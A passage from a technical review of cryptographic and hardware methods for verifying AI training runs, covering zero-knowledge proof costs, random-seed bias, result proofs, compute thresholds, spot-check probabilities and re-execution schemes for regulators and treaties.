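Proofs use numbers of up to about 256 bits, while AI chips are built to multiply numbers of 8 or 16 bits. The intermediate values in the calculation also take up far more space than the model. Xia and colleagues measured how these costs change with the length of the input in VeriLoRA:

| Model and input | Total proving time | Opening the fixed weights | Opening intermediate values | Peak GPU memory |
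|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion, 64 tokens | 38 s | 11.5 s | 6.2 s | 13.6 GB |
| 7 billion, 2,048 tokens | 253 s | 11.5 s | 54.6 s | 39.9 GB |
| 13 billion, 64 tokens | 45 s | 12.4 s | 6.7 s | 20.6 GB |
| 13 billion, 2,048 tokens | 327 s | 12.4 s | 67.7 s | 56.2 GB |

Opening the commitments to the fixed weights takes the same time for any input length, so the proving time per token falls as inputs get longer. For the 7-billion-parameter model, it falls from 0.59 seconds to 0.12. The work on intermediate values grows with input length, and recomputing them in the finite field rises from 3.6% to 16% of this model's proving time, partly because a language model compares each token with many others. Lookups take between 27% and 39% of the proving time at both model sizes.

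Memory mostly determines whether a proof can run at all. The 13-billion-parameter model with 2,048 tokens does not fit on a 40 GB card. In Liao and colleagues' tests, even the 7-billion-parameter model needed about 2.9 TB over the course of a step, and it fit on one card only because the prover handled the layers one at a time. Moving data took at most 8% of the proving time in the cases Xia and colleagues could measure.

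Because the work is spread over several operations, speeding up one has a limited effect. Xia and colleagues cite a design that made sumchecks eight times faster but the whole proof at most 1.64 times faster.

With LoRA, the prover also avoids making a new commitment to the entire model at every step, which full training would require because it changes every weight each time. For the slowest model in Liao and colleagues' tests, this commitment alone takes more than twice as long as proving a LoRA step.

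### Who picks the random seed

Even a perfect process proof may leave the prover free to pick the random choices used in training, which software derives from a number called a seed. Under Garg and colleagues' definition, the prover must commit to these choices but may still pick them. Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2025), in *Founding Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training on Optimum Vicinity*, object that a prover with this freedom can bias a model that it has trained correctly.

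Among logistic regression models trained with 1,000 different seeds, the choice of seed could reverse 13.4% and 13.5% of confident predictions on two chess datasets, and between 1.5% and 3.7% on three other datasets. The threshold for "confident" was loose, covering any probability below 0.45 or above 0.55. The percentages also combine the effects of all 1,000 seeds, so a single seed may change far fewer predictions. But the choice of seed still matters to a loan applicant whose case is close, because the lender could use it to influence her result without breaking any rule that the proof checks.

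The verifier could supply the seed instead, but the verifier would then have to take part before training begins, and the prover would have to trust it not to favour a particular outcome. A public source of random numbers removes the need for that trust. In either case, the prover must commit to its data and settings before it learns the seed, and must not be able to abandon a run and restart with a new seed. This would be a sensible rule for future training runs, but it can't fix a proof for a model that already exists. Even with a fair seed, chance still decides some close cases.

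### Proving that a model is close to the best one

Tan and colleagues propose a result proof that makes the seed largely irrelevant. The prover shows that its weights w are close to w\*, the weights that fit the committed data best. Nobody needs to know w\* for this, because

‖w − w\*‖ ≤ ‖∇L(w)‖ / λ.

L is the loss, which measures the model's errors, and ∇L(w) is its gradient, or slope, at the weights w. The loss includes a common penalty on large weights, (λ/2)‖w‖², where λ is the penalty's strength. The method requires a convex (bowl-shaped) loss. The penalty ensures that the bowl curves upwards at a rate of at least λ, so the slope at a distance d from the lowest point is at least λ · d. If the gradient has a norm of 0.01 and λ is 0.25, the weights are at most 0.01/0.25 = 0.04 from the best ones.

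For logistic regression, this also limits the change in any predicted probability to 0.25 · ‖x‖ times the distance, where ‖x‖ is the length of the applicant's feature vector. With ‖x‖ = 4 and a distance of 0.04, the limit is 0.04. If the best model predicts a 60% chance that an applicant will repay, the lender's model would predict at least 56%, whatever seed the lender used.

Rounding could make the computed bound smaller than the true one. Tan and colleagues therefore store a lower and an upper limit for every number and carry both through the calculation. They also replace the sigmoid with two sets of straight pieces, one that never rises above the curve and one that never falls below it. In their tests on logistic regression, the proven distances were between 0.0073 and 0.0084, nearly all of which came from the combined safety margins of these two measures. At a distance of 0.01, none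 of the 1,000 models they sampled changed a confident prediction, but between 10% and 16% of the less confident predictions changed in at least one model. The proofs took between 13 minutes and 4.9 hours, and the prover or verifier had to send up to 203 GB.

The prover has to prove only one gradient over the dataset, however long the training took. The circuit, which is the list of operations the proof has to cover, was up to 246 times smaller than for a proof of 1,000 passes through the data, measured in operations on single bits. Measured in multiplications of larger numbers, it was only an estimated 3.7 to 4.6 times smaller. The circuit for a process proof grows with the number of passes, so by the second measure it would be smaller than the single-gradient circuit for runs of fewer than about 200 passes.

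The method works for logistic regression and support vector machines, another simple type of classifier, but not for the networks that Kaizen covers. Their loss is not convex, so a gradient close to zero doesn't show that the weights are close to the best ones.

### Testing a committed language model

*zkLLMPoT* (October 2026) uses a result proof that does work for language models, by testing what the finished model can do. The order of events is important:

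1. The auditor chooses what to measure and which scores are acceptable.
2. The developer commits to the model's weights.
3. The auditor picks the test sequences and sends them to the developer.
4. The developer runs the model on them and proves that the committed weights produce the score it reports.

The developer commits to the weights before seeing the test sequences, so it can't adjust the weights to suit the test. The auditor still has to choose sequences that the developer could not predict. A model may do well on a public test only because its training data included the answers.

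The usual score is the model's next-token prediction loss. The auditor can also compare the loss for two groups of people, or check whether the model refuses harmful requests. In earlier research the paper cites, training on biomedical text lowered the loss on such text from 1.32 to 0.99, a change this kind of proof could easily detect.

The estimated proving time for a sequence of 512 tokens was 41 to 59 seconds for four models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and 131 seconds for a model with 13 billion. The researchers estimated these times by measuring the main operations separately, on synthetic numbers arranged in the shapes that real models use, and adding up the results, rather than timing complete proofs. Committing to the weights takes another 138 to 206 seconds for the smaller models, but the developer has to do this only once. Proving a test of 1,000 sequences one after another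 would take 11 to 16 hours for the smaller models.

The computation needed for the proof doesn't depend on the length of the training run, because the proof contains no training steps. It shows how the model performs, but not what data or steps produced it. A developer who trained on stolen medical records could pass the biomedical test, and so could one who copied the weights from a competitor. Tan and colleagues' proof at least ties the model to a committed dataset.

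*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* describes ZkAudit, which combines both kinds of proof. The developer first commits to the data and the weights and proves that training on the data produced the weights. Auditors can later ask for proofs of other properties, which apply to a model with a known origin. But the developer still has to generate the process proof. In its comparison, *zkLLMPoT* reports that this takes 328 seconds per training step for an image network with 3.5 million parameters, or almost four days for 1,000 steps.

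## Verifying the largest training runs

Garg and colleagues developed zkPoTs with fairness, privacy and ownership disputes in mind. Others soon applied the idea to governing AI development. For example, Sun and colleagues presented zkDL in 2023 as a way to assure regulators that a developer had trained a model legitimately.

Some rules already depend on how much computation was used to train a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than about 10^25 operations, and a US executive order used a threshold of 10^26 until it was revoked in 2025. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, point out that both rules relied on developers to report their own figures.

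### What a regulator would want to confirm

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) lists what a verifier could learn by monitoring a training run, including the total compute, the kind of data (such as code for exploiting software flaws), the share of steps that used reinforcement learning, and the finished model's scores on tests of its abilities. The verifier might be a government checking a company, or a state checking that a treaty partner is complying. In the treaty case, the prover may have government hackers working for it.

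Result proofs can establish the test scores, but not the compute or the data. A process proof covers the training itself, and the compute total follows from what it establishes. In a dense model, which uses every weight for every token, the forward pass takes one multiplication and one addition per weight for each token. The backward pass takes about twice as many, so

total operations ≈ 6 × weights × tokens per step × steps.

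Training a model with 400 billion weights for a million steps, with 16 million tokens per step, takes about 6 · (4 × 10^11) · (1.6 × 10^13) = 3.8 × 10^25 operations. This is roughly the figure that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, and nearly four times the EU threshold.

The total leaves out failed attempts and any compute that other models used to generate the training data. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) suggests that this compute may be a growing part of training. A developer could also start the declared run from weights it had already trained elsewhere. Shavit proposes requiring every run to start from weights that an agreed random-number generator produces from a short seed, so the verifier can check them later.

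### Undeclared runs

A proof about one training run gives no information about any other. A company with 100,000 chips could train a permitted model on 20,000 of them, prove every step, and use the other 80,000 to train a forbidden one. Better cryptography can't fix this, because an undeclared run has no commitment for anyone to check.

Baker and colleagues therefore treat undeclared computing as a separate problem. The verifier has to account for the use of every known data centre and make sure there are no hidden ones.

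Shavit proposes tracking specialised AI chips from the factory to their owners and inspecting a random sample. At random moments, each chip's firmware would save a hash of the weights in its memory. The owner would have to match every saved hash to a declared run. Shavit calculates that for an owner of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, about 770 inspections a year would give a 90% chance of catching a run of 10^25 operations within a month of its end. Catching a run the size of GPT-3's, about 3 × 10^23 operations, would take around 24,000 inspections.

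Shavit estimates that an agency would need 232 inspectors to monitor 10 million faster chips worldwide for training runs of 10^25 operations, fewer than the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. But the system would not cover chips that lack the necessary security features or chips that governments exempt for other work, such as climate modelling.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording a cluster's network traffic instead. The recordings would be raw evidence of how the owner used the chips, but the verifier would still have to compare them with the owner's declarations.

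### The case against proofs at this scale

Shavit also considered zero-knowledge proofs for checking declared runs, and judged them too inefficient for long training runs on models with billions of parameters.

Baker and colleagues estimate that proving a computation takes roughly 500,000 times as much compute as running it. They start from zkLLM, a system for proving inference, which takes 803 seconds to prove one run of a 13-billion-parameter Llama model on an A100 chip. Without a proof, the same chip can generate 668 tokens per second. If each proof covers one token, the overhead is 803 × 668, or about 536,000. With an overhead of 500,000, proving a $100 million training run would cost $50 trillion in compute.

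This estimate describes inference and probably overstates the cost of proving training, although Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite it for training. A model generating text makes a new forward pass for each token, and Xia and colleagues explain that zkLLM proves one pass at a time. In training, one pass covers all the tokens in a sequence, so one proof can too. Measurements of VeriLoRA suggest overheads between 137 and 11,100 times for fine-tuning. The objection holds even at 137 times, since the proof for a $100 million run would cost almost $14 billion.

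Baker and colleagues are also concerned that existing proof systems reveal the model's architecture, which under a treaty could mean revealing it to a rival state.

Baker and colleagues prefer six other layers of verification. Three are technical: security features built into AI chips, devices that intercept traffic between chips, and sensors such as power meters. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Each layer could provide evidence largely independently of the others, but Baker and colleagues expect that states could circumvent the technical ones until much more research is done.

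### A proposal for large-scale pre-training

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues argue that the enormous overheads come from how current systems work and not from zero-knowledge proofs as such. Their design covers the pre-training of dense models, the long first phase in which a model learns from general data. It works like this:

1. Before training, the developer commits to the dataset, the initial weights and a full description of the training procedure. The auditor receives only a hash of the description, so the architecture stays private. The auditor then picks random examples from the dataset, and the developer trains on them for one step and proves that it followed the description.
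2. The developer sets up its GPUs so that repeating a calculation gives exactly the same result, down to the last bit.
3. At every step, the developer hashes six sets of intermediate values in each layer and adds the hashes to a public chain.
4. The auditor's own devices hash the traffic between servers. Without this independent record, the developer could invent consistent hashes for a computation that never happened.
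5. Once the chain is complete, the auditor reveals a random seed that it committed to before training. The seed determines which steps, layers and individual numbers the developer must prove. The developer repeats those calculations on its GPUs and proves that the results match the earlier hashes.

Ordinary GPU training fails the requirement in step 2 because the result of adding rounded numbers depends on the order. If a computer keeps three significant digits and adds 0.4 to 100 twice, each sum rounds back to 100. If it adds the two 0.4s first, it gets 100.8, which rounds to 101. GPUs often add numbers as they become ready, so fixing the order slows the GPUs down.

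The proofs check the GPU's own floating-point arithmetic, so they apply to the model the developer actually trained rather than a fixed-point copy. Checking all of this arithmetic would take far too much computation, even for one step, so the auditor samples 4,605 entries from each large matrix product. If at least 1% of the entries are wrong, the chance of missing all of them is at most 0.99^4605, or about 10^−20. Sampling makes the proof for a step roughly 100,000 times smaller.

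Each proof can also update a running total of operations and fail if the total exceeds a declared limit. A regulator could then enforce a compute threshold without seeing the architecture.

### What the researchers measured and what they estimated

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that the changes to training would add 2–10% to the cost of a $100 million run the size of Llama 3.1 405B. The largest part of this increase is the slowdown from reproducible arithmetic, which they found ranged from 1.6% for sequences of 2,048 tokens to 8.2% for sequences of 8,192. They measured this slowdown on a 7-billion-parameter model with eight H100 chips, whereas Llama 3.1 405B was trained on 16,384 chips.

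The rest of the overhead is mostly hashing, which adds 1.6–3.3% with their current method. They expect better software to reduce this to 0.5–1.5%. The cost of the proofs is also an estimate, and they acknowledge that their assumed proving speed may be optimistic.

Large runs also often split each matrix calculation among the chips in a server, but the main test did not include this. In a separate test, the reproducible settings for combining the chips' results cut data-transfer speed by 64% or 89%. The researchers propose new software to avoid this slowdown.

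The researchers expect a deployable proof of concept to take about 36 months, until mid-2029, and list 13 open problems. The riskiest is proving a backward pass in the GPU's own arithmetic for a model with at least a million parameters. If this is impossible, they would have to redesign the protocol. Kaizen and VeriLoRA proved backward passes for larger models, but only in fixed-point arithmetic. The researchers also need a reliable way to match the bytes on a network cable to the numbers in the model.

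The design doesn't yet cover mixture-of-experts models, reinforcement learning or training across several sites. During training, a mixture-of-experts model selects which of its parts will process each token, so the developer can't describe the exact calculation in advance. In reinforcement learning, the model generates some of its own training data. With several sites, different organisations may control the network links that the auditor needs to observe. The researchers say that mixture-of-experts models and reinforcement learning are increasingly important at the frontier, so the 2–10% estimate leaves out much of what a regulator would most want to check.

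### What random checks can catch

The estimates of 500,000 times and 2–10% are for different guarantees. Baker and colleagues' figure is for proving an entire computation, which leaves a cheating developer only a negligible chance of success. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues keep records of the whole run but prove only small parts of it. Balan and colleagues describe two earlier systems, zkMLaaS and VeriML, that also use spot checks, proving randomly selected parts of training.

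If a fraction α of the steps are false, the chance that k random checks miss them all is about (1 − α)^k. With 1% of the steps false, 300 checks have about a 95% chance of finding at least one, and 1,000 checks miss them all only about 4 times in 100,000. But if only one of a million steps is false, 300 checks have a 0.03% chance of finding it, and reaching 95% would take 950,000 checks.

The developer could use a single false step to replace the model with one from an undeclared run, and then train correctly from there. The auditor could look for such a swap by checking the steps where the weights change most. Shavit suggests that a zkSNARK could prove the distance between two committed sets of weights without revealing the weights.

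The cost also depends on the number of checks. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that proving a full step would cost about $14,000. At that price, 500 to 1,000 full-step proofs would cost $7–14 million and bring the total overhead to about 9–24%. Their 2–10% estimate instead allows about $326,000 for checks during training, which pays for 10,000 checks of single operations, 600 checks of one or more layers, and only ten full steps. If 1% of the steps were false, the ten full-step checks would have less than a 10% chance of including one. The 10,000 single-operation checks would almost certainly find a false operation if those steps were false throughout, but the chance would fall to about 55% if only one of the model's 126 layers were false in each of them.

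Proving every step of an example 100,000-step run would cost $1.4 billion, 14 times the training budget. Even then, the proofs would cover only a sample of the numbers in each step.

Verifying a compute limit takes fewer checks, because a developer has to cheat on a large scale to gain much. If it secretly trains on ten times the declared data, about 90% of the steps will use examples outside the commitment, and two checks will expose this with 99% probability. Catching a developer that used only 10% more data than declared would take 49 checks. The auditor's network devices would also reveal extra steps. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues put the cost of these checks at $15,000–25,000. Verifying a ban on certain data would take far more checks, since the forbidden examples might appear in only a few steps.

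### Re-execution, trusted hardware and Training Witnesses

Instead of a zero-knowledge proof, Shavit proposes repeating parts of the training on a cluster that both the developer and the verifier trust. The developer first gives the verifier hashes of its data, settings and saved weights. The verifier chooses segments of the training run to check, and the developer loads the real data into the cluster, which has no outside connection or permanent storage. The cluster checks the hashes, repeats the training and reports only whether the result is close enough to the recorded weights. Repeating 1% of the steps takes about 1% of the original compute, but the developer also has to store checkpoints that may take up terabytes each.

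This method builds on proof-of-learning and shares its vulnerability to fake training records. A state might even spend more on a fake than on the original training. Shavit suggests that verifiers keep some of their tests secret, and that developers commit to their data and settings before training begins. It is unclear how this commitment would work for reinforcement learning, where much of the data doesn't exist yet.

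*OVIG* (2026) uses re-execution to check paid training jobs. A committee re-runs randomly chosen intervals of the training, and the provider is paid only if every interval passes. The customer must publish the initial model and the dataset, so this version would not suit a secret frontier model.

Trusted hardware can do the checking without a separate neutral cluster. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) repeats selected parts of fine-tuning inside a trusted execution environment, an isolated area of a processor that can certify which code it ran. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) describes FlexHEG, a proposal to put a security processor in a tamper-proof enclosure to record training activity. The verifier then has to trust the chip's maker. Shavit warns that an owner with unlimited physical access can defeat a chip's protections, so his own plan includes inspections. Peigné-Lefebvre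 and colleagues expect custom verification chips to take six to ten years.

*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) proposes a system meant for checking research claims. At every training step, a program on the developer's machine records hashes of the data, the optimiser's state and a compressed version of the weights. It also repeats randomly chosen steps to check that the developer followed the declared procedure. For a 2-billion-parameter model, the system increased training time by up to 19% and memory use by up to 11%. The verifier can later ask whether the developer trained on a particular example.

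The verifier needs the initial training state and the final weights. It also needs the training data to confirm that the developer used every example it claims to have used. The fast version assumes that the developer can't forge or alter the recording program, which Liu and Sharma protect by obfuscating its code. That assumption may be reasonable for a research leaderboard, but much less so against a government with skilled hackers. Liu and Sharma also describe a version that uses cryptographic proofs instead of obfuscation.

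| Method | Extra computation | What the verifier learns | What the verifier must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues' design | 2–10% (estimate) | hashes, number of layers, approximate size | cryptography and network devices |
| Jointly trusted cluster | repeating the chosen segments | hashes, pass or fail, some distances between weights | the cluster and the tests for fake records |
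| Trusted hardware | repeating the chosen parts, or recording activity | hashes and the result of the check | the chip's maker and its physical security |
| Training Witnesses | up to 19% more time at 2 billion parameters | initial state, final weights, answers about the data | the obfuscated recording program |

A jointly trusted cluster is probably the most practical of these for a domestic regulator, which can choose the equipment and punish a company that refuses to cooperate. Rival states would first have to agree on whose chips to use and how to guard them. Baker and colleagues' list of problems that still need work includes building clusters that both sides can physically secure.
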